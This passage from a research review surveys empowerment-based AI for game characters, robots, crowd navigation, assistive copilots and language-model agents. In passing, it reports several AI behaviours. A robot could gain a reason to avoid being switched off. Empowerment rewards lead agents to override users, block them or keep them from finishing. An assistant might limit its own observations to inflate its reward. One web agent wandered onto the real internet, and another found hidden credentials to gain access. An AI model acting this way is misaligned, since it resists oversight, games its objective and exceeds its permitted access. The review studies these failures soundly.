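The choice of game could therefore explain the whole difference. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016) tested their companion in scenes built around its three duties, where it had an obvious way to help, such as shooting an enemy that was about to kill the player. In a game without such dangers, a companion may have little to do except keep out of the way, but an opponent that can block or shoot can harm the player in almost any game.

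Another possibility is that the points in the test game had little connection to the player's options. Guckelsberger and colleagues expect CEM to work in games where progress gives the player more options and influence, such as by collecting resources or stronger weapons. Points that only add to a total give the player nothing new to do. The dungeon game's goal tile is an even harder case, because if the game stops when the player reaches it, the player's empowerment falls to zero, as it does when the player dies. A companion that maximises the player's empowerment would then have a reason to keep the player from finishing, and an opponent would have a reason to let them finish.

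A short horizon might also limit a companion more than an opponent. Blocking a path or wounding the player reduces their options immediately, while clearing the way to something valuable ten moves away may not change those options within two or three moves. The companion's neglect of non-fatal wounds before the health correction is one example. Running the same maps with several horizons could test this explanation. If it is correct, the companion should improve as the horizon lengthens, at least until the horizon is so long that every position looks equally good.

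CEM's assumption that the player acts at random may also be at fault, particularly when the player plans its moves. Guckelsberger and colleagues note that, in the lava scene, the flying opponent treated the player as equally likely to follow it into the lava or stay on the platform. They propose modelling the player as maximising its own empowerment instead, and eventually inferring the player's actual goals. They advise against assuming that the player is hostile in return, because many players would rather avoid an opponent than fight it.

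This assumption can explain only so much, because the player's term in the formula comes before the player's next move and takes a maximum over the player's actions, so a wrong guess about that move does not directly distort it. The guess does enter the other two terms, where an error could make a supportive character flee from a harmless player, as the companion did before it had the trust function, or wait in a place the player has no reason to visit. An opponent is subject to the same error but may tolerate more mistakes, since a single successful push or shot can do lasting damage, while a companion usually has to stay useful for longer.

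The comparison with a random character also does not show why the player's score was lower. If the hostile setting used the same three terms as the 2018 opponent, it also rewarded the character for its own empowerment and for its influence over the player. A character rewarded only for its own empowerment might still lower the player's score by blocking corridors and occupying useful tiles. One could test this by running the same games with the weight on the player's empowerment set to zero and recording the player's empowerment throughout. If the score fell just as far, the negative weight on the player's empowerment would not be the cause.

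## Robots that try not to take control away from people nearby

Salge and Polani proposed in 2017 that real robots should maximise three empowerment values instead of following Isaac Asimov's three laws. Asimov's fictional robots may not injure a human or let one come to harm, must follow human orders unless this would cause harm, and must protect themselves unless this conflicts with the other two laws. A robot cannot apply a law against "harm" without understanding the word, and even lawyers disagree about what it covers. To calculate empowerment, a robot needs only a model of what it and the person can do and perceive. Salge and Polani intended the three values as secondary guidelines, not a complete ethics, for a robot that already has a main job. The values could, for example, help it choose between several equally good ways of doing that job.

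| Quantity | Channel | Intended behaviour | Nearest law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | Person's actions to person's sensors | Keep out of the person's way, remove obstacles and threats | First |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | Person's actions to robot's sensors | Stay where the person can affect it, react reliably | Second |
| Robot empowerment | Robot's actions to robot's sensors | Avoid damage, traps and shutdown | Third |

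The transfer channel runs in the opposite direction from the game companion's, so the robot gains nothing by taking control from the person. Salge and Polani also point out that a person can influence a robot through its reactions, for example by beckoning it over. A robot can strengthen this influence by reacting more reliably, but nobody should expect people to become more predictable for a robot.

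### A laser, a safety cut-out and a robot that copies

Salge and Polani's own simulations each contain one person and one robot on a flat floor, and the robot does not carry out a task. They calculated one of the three values for each place where the robot could stand and mapped the results. A robot maximising that value would move towards the highest values on the map.

In one simulation, a laser beam blocked the person's path but could not hurt the robot. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam, because the person could then walk past. This held only when the person was close enough to the beam to use the gap. The person's empowerment was low when the robot stood right beside them. Once the robot was far away, its position made no difference to the person's empowerment, so a robot guided only by that value would have no reason to come back, as with the game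 companion.

In another simulation, a safety cut-out stopped the robot whenever the person was within a fixed distance. The robot's own empowerment was zero inside that circle and began to drop in a ring just outside it, since the person might step forward. Human-to-robot transfer empowerment was highest in this ring, because there the person could choose whether to stop the robot. The robot would therefore approach the ring to increase transfer empowerment but avoid it to preserve its own empowerment. Its behavior would depend on how the two values were weighted, and Salge and Polani did not combine the two maps.

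Salge and Polani then gave the robot a fixed habit of copying the person's movements whenever it could see them. Transfer empowerment was now high wherever the robot had a clear view of the person, except inside the cut-out circle. In a simplified version, a person with five possible moves would have log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of influence over the robot's position. They would have the same influence if the robot always moved in the opposite direction. Salge and Polani accept this because any consistent reaction lets people learn to use their own movements as commands. A consistent reaction still falls short of obedience, though, and its consistency may not matter to someone who beckons the robot and sees it back away.

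The one physical robot they describe comes from a 2013 study by Leu and colleagues. The robot followed a person through a room with obstacles but avoided a narrow passage, which would have lowered its own empowerment. Its programmers had hand-coded it to follow the person, and its model did not cover the person's behaviour. So the experiment shows that a real robot can use an empowerment map to steer, but not that it can protect somebody else's control.

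### Problems with the proposal

Salge and Polani regard the method's short horizon as a critical limitation. A robot that protects a person's empowerment might stop a bullet or keep the person from falling into a pit. It would do badly with measures that restrict people now but benefit them later, such as environmental laws. They consider the method best suited to preventing immediate obstruction, which is one reason to try it on robots that move among pedestrians.

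The robot also has to recognise people and guess what they can do and sense. If its model of a person is poor, it cannot tell which of the person's actions lead to which results, and this uncertainty lowers its estimate of the person's control just as real interference would. The robot could therefore mistake a flaw in its model for a real loss of control.

The three values also need weights. If they were strictly ranked, as Asimov ranked his laws, the robot would in practice follow only the top one, the person's empowerment, because almost every choice changes it slightly. Salge and Polani give the example of a robot that must either scratch one person or let every robot on earth be destroyed. They suggest that a long enough horizon might settle such cases. People would have fewer options in a world without robots, so a robot that looked far enough ahead would protect itself, and respond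 to people, for the sake of human empowerment alone. Nobody had tested this conjecture. One drawback is that a robot that considers itself useful to people would also have a reason to avoid being switched off.

Finally, their calculation is open-loop, so it does not account for how the person and the robot respond to each other within the horizon. The example of the copying robot shows how much such responses can matter.

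### Rewarding a robot for pedestrians' control

In *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020) trained a simulated robot, which they call the socially compliant robot (SCR), to cross a crowd while keeping the pedestrians' empowerment high. Each pedestrian's state is a grid centred on that pedestrian, and each cell records whether someone is there and how they are moving. The horizon is a single time step.

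Pedestrians can walk in any direction at many speeds, so the researchers could not list every action. They used three neural networks instead:

- The source network proposes actions for a hypothetical person.
- The transition network predicts how the person's grid will look after an action.
- The planning network sees the grid before and after, and guesses which action the person took.

If u is the action, z the grid before it and z′ the grid after it, the estimate is the average of

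ln q(u | z, z′) − ln ω(u | z),

where q is the planning network's probability for the action and ω is the source network's. The difference is large when the result gives the action away. With four equally likely moves and a guesser that always identifies the right one, it is ln 1 − ln ¼ = 1.39, which equals 2 bits. If the result reveals nothing, q is no better than ω and the difference is zero. An imperfect guesser can only make the average too low, so the estimate is a lower bound. The source network learns to propose actions that raise the estimate, which brings it closer to the maximum in the definition of empowerment.

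The robot's reward at each step was

0.75 × (estimated human empowerment) + 0.25 × (navigation reward).

The navigation reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision, with a smaller penalty for coming within 0.2 metres of someone. So the robot had a reason to keep its distance even without the empowerment term.

The tests used a crowd-navigation simulator built by other researchers, with five simulated pedestrians who followed a standard collision-avoidance rule called ORCA. Over 500 test episodes, the new robot reached its goal 99% of the time and had a collision rate of 0.001. A learning-based robot called SARL, which accounts for interactions in the crowd but has no empowerment reward, also reached its goal 99% of the time, with a collision rate of 0.002. That difference is less than one collision in 500 episodes. Two other learning methods, CADRL and LSTM-RL, collided more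 often (0.035 and 0.022). A robot using ORCA had no collisions but took the longest to reach its goal, at 12.3 seconds.

SARL and the new robot differed most clearly in how long pedestrians took to reach their destinations. For comparison, van der Heiden and colleagues included a robot that the pedestrians could not see, so it could not slow them down.

| Robot | Robot's travel time (s) | Pedestrians' travel time (s) | Separation (m) | Jerk (m/s³) |
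|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible to pedestrians | 11.5 | 9.1 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| SARL | 10.6 | 10.7 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| SCR (rewarded for human empowerment) | 10.9 | 9.1 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

The invisible robot serves as a reference policy because it shows how fast people walk when the robot does not affect them. SARL added 1.6 seconds, or about 18%, to people's journeys, while the new robot added no measurable time and arrived only 0.3 seconds later than SARL. In one example, the new robot waited for people to pass, whereas SARL went straight ahead and made two of them change course. The new robot also moved more smoothly, with less jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). This fits the theory, since people find it harder to predict the results of their own steps when a robot near them moves erratically.

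The comparison doesn't show that empowerment was necessary. The new reward also gave relatively less weight to reaching the goal, which alone could make a robot more patient. A robot rewarded directly for short human journeys or smooth movement might have done just as well. The results also don't include the pedestrians' empowerment, so we can't tell whether the robot increased it, as it was trained to do.

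In a separate test, thirty people each controlled one simulated pedestrian who had to cross a simulated robot's path. They rated the robot's social behaviour from 1 to 10 and gave the new robot the highest scores. The invisible robot and SARL had similar median scores, even though the invisible robot kept twice as far from pedestrians as SARL did in the main tests.

### Human empowerment as a score for other robots

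*In Search of a Lost Metric* (Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues, 2025) used pedestrians' empowerment to evaluate four existing navigation methods, not to train the robot. The methods were SARL, ORCA without an extra safety margin, a learning method called SAC, and driving in a straight line at constant speed. The simulator was a modified version of CrowdNav, in which everyone starts on a circle and tries to reach the opposite side. The simulated pedestrians again used ORCA. The study did not involve real people or physical robots.

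Pedestrians' empowerment was high at the start, fell as everyone converged on the centre and recovered as they moved apart. It was also lower when there were more pedestrians. To compare the methods, the researchers ran 500 trials with each and averaged empowerment over every pedestrian's whole journey. SAC and the straight-line robot each differed significantly from all the other methods. The overall test statistic implies that method accounted for about 62% of the variation in how the trials ranked, which is a large effect. The paper plots the empowerment values but gives no average in bits for any method.

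Trial length would differ between methods, so a large difference in their scores does not show that the score measures control. This is a practical concern because SAC reached its goal in 99% of trials, ORCA in 45.6%, SARL in 44% and the straight-line robot in 5%. The paper counts collisions and timeouts together as failures and does not report travel times.

Baddam and colleagues ended a trial early if there was a collision, but still included it in the average empowerment. Suppose a pedestrian has 3 bits of empowerment on the way to the centre, 1 bit in the crush and 3 bits afterwards, and each stage lasts equally long. The average for a full crossing is 2.33 bits, but if the robot hits someone just as the crush begins, the trial stops and the average is 3 bits. A robot could therefore improve its score by hitting people early. Baddam and colleagues acknowledge that a method with a low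 success rate can have higher empowerment, and treat each number as useful on its own. The two numbers would be easier to interpret if a collision counted as a loss of control.

Averaging across people can also hide how much control one person loses. If a robot takes 1 bit of control from one of five pedestrians and nothing from the rest, the mean falls by only 0.2 bits. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) therefore includes the distribution of power between individuals in its objective, measuring each person's power by the variety of goals they can attain.

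The estimate may also not measure what it is meant to. Baddam and colleagues use the same kind of grid and the same three networks as the 2020 study but train the networks differently. Their source network imitates the actions it observes, so the estimate is closer to effective empowerment than to the maximum in their definition. As printed, the training rule for the planning network rewards it for agreeing with the source network, not for identifying the action a person took. If the two networks agreed perfectly, the estimate would be zero regardless of how much control the person had.

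The grid records only a pedestrian's neighbours, so when a person walks alone it stays empty whatever they do, and their exact empowerment is zero. With a few neighbours nearby, the person's steps would change the grid, which would raise their empowerment. The fall in empowerment in larger crowds must therefore come from something other than lost room to move, perhaps from neighbours whose movements are hard to predict, or from the estimator itself.

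### Being close and being in the way

In principle, empowerment distinguishes a robot that is only close to a person from one that constrains them. In the game calculations, an opponent standing right beside a player in open space reduced the player's three-step empowerment by 0.18 bits. The box placed right next to the bystander in the corridor reduced the bystander's empowerment by 2 bits. Both were one cell away and neither involved a collision, so counting close approaches would treat them alike.

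Neither pedestrian study tested a case like the corridor. Their grids contain moving neighbours but no walls or doors, and van der Heiden and colleagues left the effect of stationary objects for later work. Their one-step horizon would also be too short to detect a robot blocking the only exit on the far side of a room.

The best evidence for a difference is in the table above, where SARL and the new robot kept almost the same distance from people (0.41 and 0.43 metres), but people took 1.6 seconds longer to get past SARL. This shows that measuring distance isn't always enough to detect an obstruction. But the obstruction showed up in travel time, which is much easier to measure than empowerment.

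Baddam and colleagues argue that their empowerment score is more informative than a standard measure of discomfort. In one ORCA trial, discomfort stayed at zero for most of the run and jumped when people came very close, while empowerment fell gradually beforehand. But the discomfort measure is a yes-or-no test of distance, and the distance itself would also have fallen gradually. This single trial doesn't show that empowerment adds anything to a plain record of distances. It also can't show how much of the fall in empowerment the robot caused, since the pedestrians were crowding one another as well. Running the same trials with an invisible robot, as in the 2020 study, would separate the robot's effect from the pedestrians'.

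Other researchers have looked for simpler measures of who restricts whom. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (2023) introduced a measure called FeAR, first for agents moving on a grid. It compares the number of actions left to a person after the robot's actual move, n, with the number they would have had if the robot had made a reference move, n_ref:

FeAR = (n_ref − n) / n_ref.

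A robot that leaves someone four of five possible moves has a FeAR of 0.2. If each move leads to a different place, the person's one-step empowerment falls by log₂(5/4) = 0.32 bits, so here the two measures express the same loss on different scales. A negative FeAR means that the robot left the person more possible moves than the reference move would have. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) extended the measure to continuous movement and let the reference moves represent what people expect of one another. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) applied it to groups. A group measure is useful when, for example, two robots block the same doorway. Removing only one would not free the person, so neither would count as responsible on its own.

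Engineers at Honda's European research institute took a different approach and asked who had to give way. If a robot and a pedestrian walk straight at each other and one steps aside, they pass at the same distance whichever of them moved. Wenzel and Probst (2025), in *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot*, note that none of the common measures specifically captures this difference. Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025), in *Responsibility and Engagement*, calculate it from the predicted closest distance d if both agents continue at their current velocity. With r₁ and r₂ as their radii, the potential conflict is

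max(0, 1 − d / (r₁ + r₂)),

which is 1 on a direct collision course and 0 if they would just miss each other. At every moment, the method works out how much lower the conflict is than it would be if one agent had kept its previous velocity. That agent gets credit for the reduction. If only the pedestrian steps aside, the pedestrian has 100% of the responsibility for resolving the conflict and the robot has none.

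They also simulated a robot crossing a 10-by-10-metre square with 20 pedestrians. When the robot ignored the pedestrians, their median share of the collision avoidance was about 99%. A short-sighted robot that reacted only to imminent collisions took on about 3%, and one that looked further ahead took on about 33%. A robot could thus avoid many collisions and still leave most of the work of avoiding them to the people around it.

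Probst and colleagues say that whether a low share is a fault depends on the context. A pedestrian who fails to avoid a robot coming from behind, for example, has done nothing wrong. Their measure assumes that everyone would otherwise keep moving in a straight line, so it works best in open space. It predicts no encounter between two agents standing still, so it would miss a person stuck behind a parked robot. Empowerment could detect that loss of control if the model included the walls and predicted far enough ahead.

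These measures of movement don't establish how people feel. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) still uses minimum distance as its main comparison with earlier robots, because it is the most popular measure of comfort. But it cites work with a remote-controlled robot that found minimum distance was not enough to judge comfort, and the pedestrians in its own study focused on the robot's speed when giving their ratings. A fast robot may frighten someone without removing any of their options. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of people and robots in transit spaces, observes that most research on social navigation takes place in simulations and laboratories.

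Some evidence suggests that people notice empowerment itself. Salge and Polani cite a 2013 study by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when empowerment was high. For household robots, *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) uses a six-item questionnaire to measure how much control people feel they have. Baddam and colleagues call for user studies to test whether their score matches what pedestrians perceive.

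## Assistants that raise a person's control without knowing the person's goal

Most designers try to make an assistant infer its user's goal. The assistant starts with a list of possible goals and, after each of the user's moves, gives more weight to the goals that the move brings closer. Suppose the list contains two equally likely goals, one to the left and one to the right, and that users step towards their goal 80% of the time. After one step to the left, the assistant gives the left-hand goal a probability of 80%, and after two steps 94%. It would assign the same probabilities if the user were heading for a different goal on the left that wasn't on the list.

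Robot arms that share control with a person still work by inferring the person's goal from a list. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) divides the job into listing the likely goals, inferring which one the person has, and turning that goal into movements. It calls the choice of which goals to list critical.

*AvE* proposed rewarding the assistant for the user's empowerment, so that it never has to guess the user's goal. In one of its illustrations, a robot controls four doors, and a person wants to go through door C. The robot opens door B if it guesses the goal wrongly, but opens both B and C if it maximises the person's empowerment. In the second case, it leaves door A shut because the person would not fit through it, and door D because it leads to the same place as C.

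### What a wrong guess costs

Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in a small grid where blocks trap a simulated user who cannot move them. The assistant can move the blocks but cannot see the user's goal. The table gives the results of 100 trials with the user in the centre of the grid and a block on each side. The step counts leave out failed trials.

| Assistant | User reached goal | Mean steps |
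|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Chooses between two goals, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Chooses between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Treats every cell as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises the user's empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Guessing the user's goal worked best when the list of possible goals was short and correct. Guessing failed when the assistant put a block on the user's goal. The user then stopped and waited beside the block, so the assistant learned nothing more about where they wanted to go. Empowerment avoided this but took nearly twice as many steps as guessing from a correct short list. The differences were smaller when the user was in a corner behind two blocks, where guessing from a wrong or overlong list still succeeded in 90% to 92% of trials.

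A better goal-inference method might have treated the user's waiting as a clue, so these figures do not show the limits of goal inference in general. Du and colleagues suggest combining goal inference with empowerment, because an assistant that switched to empowerment at that point would move the block away again.

Even an assistant that correctly guesses the user's goal can leave the user with less to do. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot that carries the person to the other end leaves them less to do than one that clears a path. In a study reported in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), 24 people used a robot arm to grasp objects. They felt less in control the more the arm acted on its own towards the goal.

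### A copilot for a simulated lander

Du and colleagues also tested their idea with human players in the video game Lunar Lander. The player fires three thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program replaces the player's input when it estimates that another input would give a much better result. The program has access to the lander's position and motion and the player's last 20 inputs, but not to the location of the flags.

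Calculating empowerment would have taken too long in a live game, so the researchers used a substitute. From the lander's current state, the program simulates ten random sequences of actions and takes the variance of the final positions, which measures how widely they are spread. The copilot's reward is

(game reward) + c × (variance of final positions),

where c is a weight. The game reward includes points for landing between the flags, so the copilot did get feedback about the goal during training. The method removes the need to infer the goal, but in this experiment it still used a signal of success.

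Variance and empowerment can rank people's control differently. Someone who can reach only two places ten metres apart has 1 bit of empowerment and a variance of 25. Someone who can reach eleven places spaced evenly over the same ten metres has 3.46 bits but a variance of only 10. Variance also fails to distinguish noise from control. If we code the storeroom gate as 1 for open and 0 for shut, a bystander who picks settings at random produces a variance of 0.25 whether the robot never reverses the setting or reverses it half the time, but their empowerment falls from 1 bit in the first case to 0 in the second. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute for empowerment assumes that noise is low and equally strong everywhere.

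Twenty people played 50 games with each of two copilots, one trained with the variance bonus and one without. They landed successfully in 33% of games with the bonus-trained copilot and 17% with the other, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They also agreed more strongly that the bonus-trained copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 versus 5.55 on a seven-point scale).

Players also rated their own control higher, at 4.7 against 3.6, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. They commented that the copilot steadied the lander but left them less control over the sideways thrusters. These comments make sense because the simulated sequences start from the lander's state and do not involve the copilot. The bonus therefore measures how steerable the lander is, regardless of how much of the steering the player does.

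In tests with simulated players, the researchers tried values of the weight c from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results at 0.001. When c was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because landing ends the game and with it the player's options. The goal tile in the dungeon game caused the same problem.

### Counting the places someone else could reach

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn by watching, without a simulator for trying out another agent's actions. They call the agent that receives help the leader, and proposed three measures of its choice:

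- *Discrete choice* is the number of states the leader can reach in n steps.
- *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, given how the leader behaves.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action.

Papers that use these measures justify them with theoretical work showing that, for most possible goals, the best course of action tends to keep options open. Giving a person more options is therefore a reasonable bet for a helper that knows nothing about the person's goal, but it isn't guaranteed to help with any particular goal.

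If every action has one certain result, entropic choice equals effective empowerment. In a noisy world, entropic choice is larger because it doesn't subtract the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Franzmeyer and colleagues calculate it as though the helper's actions were known, so a helper can't raise its score just by acting erratically. This does not solve the gate problem. The bystander's random choice of setting still makes the outcome uncertain by 1 bit to someone who knows what the robot will do, even if the bystander cannot foresee the reversals and has no control.

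Immediate choice is easy to calculate, but it measures how undecided the leader is. It is 2.32 bits when the leader is equally likely to take any of five actions. If the leader takes one action 90% of the time and chooses equally among the other four the rest of the time, it drops to 0.67 bits, even if all five actions remain available. By this measure, a leader that knows exactly what to do would therefore appear to need help.

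In the first experiment, the helper could open a door by standing on a switch, and the leader had to go through the door to reach an apple. The helper learned to open the door if it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future. In a second layout, the apple lay at the end of a dead-end passage, and the leader could reach it without help because the door was always open. With a short horizon and a high weight on the future, the helper blocked the leader by standing in the entrance to the passage, because a leader in a dead end has few choices.

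A longer horizon solved this, since the leader could walk back out within the steps the helper considered. It would not help the lander, because a lander in that game cannot take off again. Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran the AvE method with horizons from 1 to 12 steps. The method opened the door only at horizons of 2 to 5 and left the passage clear only at 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked in both layouts.

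The next game required two agents to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. A helper rewarded for the leader's immediate choice did about as well as one rewarded for collecting apples. In a game of tag with three pursuers, three helpers rewarded for the leader's choice protected it from being caught better than helpers that shared the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this was because choice changes at every step, whereas a penalty for being caught gives feedback only occasionally.

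All the leaders in these experiments were computer programs. In the apple and tag games, the researchers took the leader's action probabilities directly from its program instead of having the helper estimate them. Those two results show that the reward can work, but not that a helper could calculate it just by watching the leader.

### Learning the estimate from experience

Testing random action sequences becomes less useful as the environment grows, because most of them lead to uninteresting outcomes. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* instead introduced Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), which learns to estimate effective empowerment from the user's actual behavior.

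The researchers record many pairs of an earlier and a later state, with a random gap between them. They then train neural networks to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. One score uses the user's action and the other does not. Apart from a constant, the difference between the two scores approaches

log [ P(later state | state, user's action) / P(later state | state) ].

Suppose a user at a fork chooses left or right equally often and ends up on the chosen side 90% of the time. When they end up on the chosen side, the ratio is 0.9/0.5, which gives 0.85 bits. When they don't, it is 0.1/0.5, which gives −2.32 bits. The average is 0.53 bits, the same as for the gate with a 10% reversal rate. The assistant receives this difference as its reward and learns by trial and error to bring the user to places where their actions affect the outcome.

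Myers and colleagues also proved a link between this quantity and how well the user does:

√E ≤ (β/e) × J,

where E is effective empowerment added up over time, with later steps counting less, and J is the user's average reward over all possible goals, on a scale from 0 to 1. β measures how consistently the user chooses better actions over worse ones, and e is about 2.72. If β is 10, for example, an E of 1 natural unit (1.44 bits) guarantees an average reward of at least 0.27.

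The proof assumes a long horizon, a user who can eventually reach every state, and possible rewards spread evenly over all states. Under these assumptions, an action predicts where the user ends up only to the extent that it reveals their goal. The result is a lower bound on the average over all goals, so the value for a particular user's goal may fall below it.

Another line of work builds the range of possible goals into the measure. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) designs an objective based on people's ability to pursue a wide variety of goals, taking into account their limited rationality and social norms. In the related *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the robot does not form beliefs about which goals people actually have.

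Myers and colleagues tested ESR in grids with two to ten movable blocks. ESR matched AvE in the easiest grid and did much better in the harder ones, where AvE performed worse than an assistant acting at random. They then tested ESR in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The simulated user had learned to play by imitating recorded behaviour. The table shows the average game reward with each kind of assistant.

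| Kitchen | ESR | Infers the user's reward | AvE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR beat the random assistant by 21% to 40%. It also beat the assistant that infers the person's reward, but this is weaker evidence for ESR, because that assistant did worse than the random one in the Cramped Room kitchen and many better ways of guessing a goal probably exist. The AvE assistant did far worse still in that kitchen, which shows how much a poor estimate of empowerment can harm the person the assistant is meant to help.

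In one Coordination Ring game, the ESR assistant waited for the user to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to it, although a second pot was almost full. Myers and colleagues present this as following the user's lead, but it might also delay the next dish. The method requires the assistant to observe the user's actions, and they did not test it with real people. They also warn that an assistant able to limit its own observations might learn to do so to increase its reward.

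### Measuring control in text

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) adapted this estimator to text in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. Methods that count states have trouble with text because different words can describe the same state, as in "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2". Their method, EELMA, first converts each text into a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. In two text-based games where they could calculate effective empowerment directly, the estimates ranked states in a similar order to the true values (rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94).

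One study measured the empowerment of the language model itself, not of anyone it was helping, to test whether empowerment could indicate a model's general ability. It tested four models, including GPT-4o, on four simulated websites. On three of the sites, models with more empowerment tended to score better (correlations of 0.83 to 0.94). There was no such relationship on the shopping site, possibly because the tasks there depended more on reasoning about prices than on finding pages.

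Two other results show how the measure can mislead. On the simulated Reddit site, one model left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its runs. It had a high empowerment score because it could reach many more pages, but it did badly on its tasks. In a retail customer-service test, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they invented invalid commands that produced a variety of error messages. The models' actions did affect what they saw next, but not in a way that helped them or a customer.

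The measure was better at identifying one important event, an agent gaining access to more of a system. Song and colleagues hid a username and password on a website and had GPT-4o find them and log in, which it did in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details had an average score of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the second figure reflects error in the estimate. The higher score indicates that the agent has gained access, without anyone having to define such events in advance. Determining whether a user lost control at the same moment would require estimating the user's empowerment as well.

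### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained language models to help programmers by suggesting the next piece of code. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part based on a wrong assumption. Their method, Empower, trains the assistant to write what the programmer would obviously write anyway and to stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

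To find that point, the researchers take a finished program, pick a random place in it and use a language model to estimate how likely the following text is. A *token* is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the likelihood of the whole passage. The assistant learns to suggest the longest passage whose likelihood stays above 2^−η, where η is a setting. If η is 0.32, the minimum is 0.8. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.5. The first three have a combined likelihood of 0.91, and the fourth brings it down to 0.46, so the suggestion ends after the third.

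The mutual information between a programmer's next token and the later text cannot exceed the entropy of that token. If the next token is nearly certain, writing it gives the programmer almost no effective empowerment, and the assistant might as well write it. But a token that is hard to predict does not necessarily give the programmer meaningful control. A variable's name, for example, may be hard to predict and may reappear throughout the program without affecting what the program does. The method still treats such a name as a decision for the programmer.

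Ellis and colleagues first tested three assistants on 554 competitive programming problems, with a language model playing the programmer. With Gemma 3 as the programmer, 17% to 18% of programs passed all their tests when the assistant had Empower training, and at most 10% did with any other version of the same assistant. With a larger model as the programmer, the gain ranged from 2 to 11 percentage points, and the smallest gain could easily be due to chance. None of these comparisons includes a programmer working alone.

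Eighteen people then tried two assistants without knowing which was which. The comparison assistant was the same model without the special training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| Result | Empower | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would prefer to use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Average length of a suggestion (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |
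| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Although Empower had the higher acceptance rate, people accepted fewer of its suggestions; the figures work out to about 17 per person, compared with 21 for the other assistant. Deletions also fell by less than the length of the suggestions did. If accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted about 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% of the text they accepted from the other assistant. Participants may therefore have preferred Empower largely because it interrupted them less.

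With simulated programmers, limiting an untrained assistant to 10 tokens did not produce the same gains, so brevity alone does not explain those results. But the human study used an η of 4, which lets a suggestion continue until its likelihood falls to about 6%, a much looser standard for "obvious" than the 80% used in the simulations. The paper does not report whether participants solved more problems or how much empowerment they had with either assistant. The study shows that people like an assistant that holds back, which gives some support to the idea behind the method, but it does not measure whether their control increased.

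Research on conversation has so far concentrated on detecting disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses the term more broadly than a loss of bits, to include cases where a user leaves a value judgement to the assistant. Developers train assistants partly with *preference models*, which score replies by how likely people are to prefer them. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write several replies to each test prompt and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. A standard preference model did not strongly favour disempowering replies. The paper nevertheless warns that training on such scores may not reduce disempowerment if people's ratings mostly reflect how satisfied they feel at the time. It proposes preference models that include empowerment as a training signal.

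### One helper and one person helped

None of these experiments measured how the help affected other people. The experiments with the lander, the kitchens and the code editor each had one assistant and one user. Franzmeyer and colleagues included more agents in two of their tests, but the pursuers in the game of tag were opponents the helpers were supposed to obstruct.

In their other test, a helper divided three kinds of resource between two simulated consumers, each of whom disliked one kind. When the helper maximised both consumers' choice, 7% to 8% of the consumers' attempts to consume a resource failed because they did not have it, compared with 34% when the helper handed out resources at random. Neither consumer was a bystander, because the helper was working for both.

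In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, an earlier version of their study of bystanders, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) point out this gap in research on empowerment-based assistance. Their example is a hospital robot meant to assist a nurse but sharing the corridors with patients and other staff.

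## An assistant that helps one person and restricts another

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained simulated assistants to raise one person's empowerment and recorded what happened to a second person in the same grid. The second person usually lost empowerment, although the assistant's reward did not refer to them. They first reported this in *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, a conference abstract about caregiving, where family members and carers may share the space with the person receiving help. A full paper followed in November 2025, with experiments in four hand-made grids. The revised version, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, has a fourth author, Claire Jie Zhang, and adds a theorem and tests on 400 computer-generated layouts.

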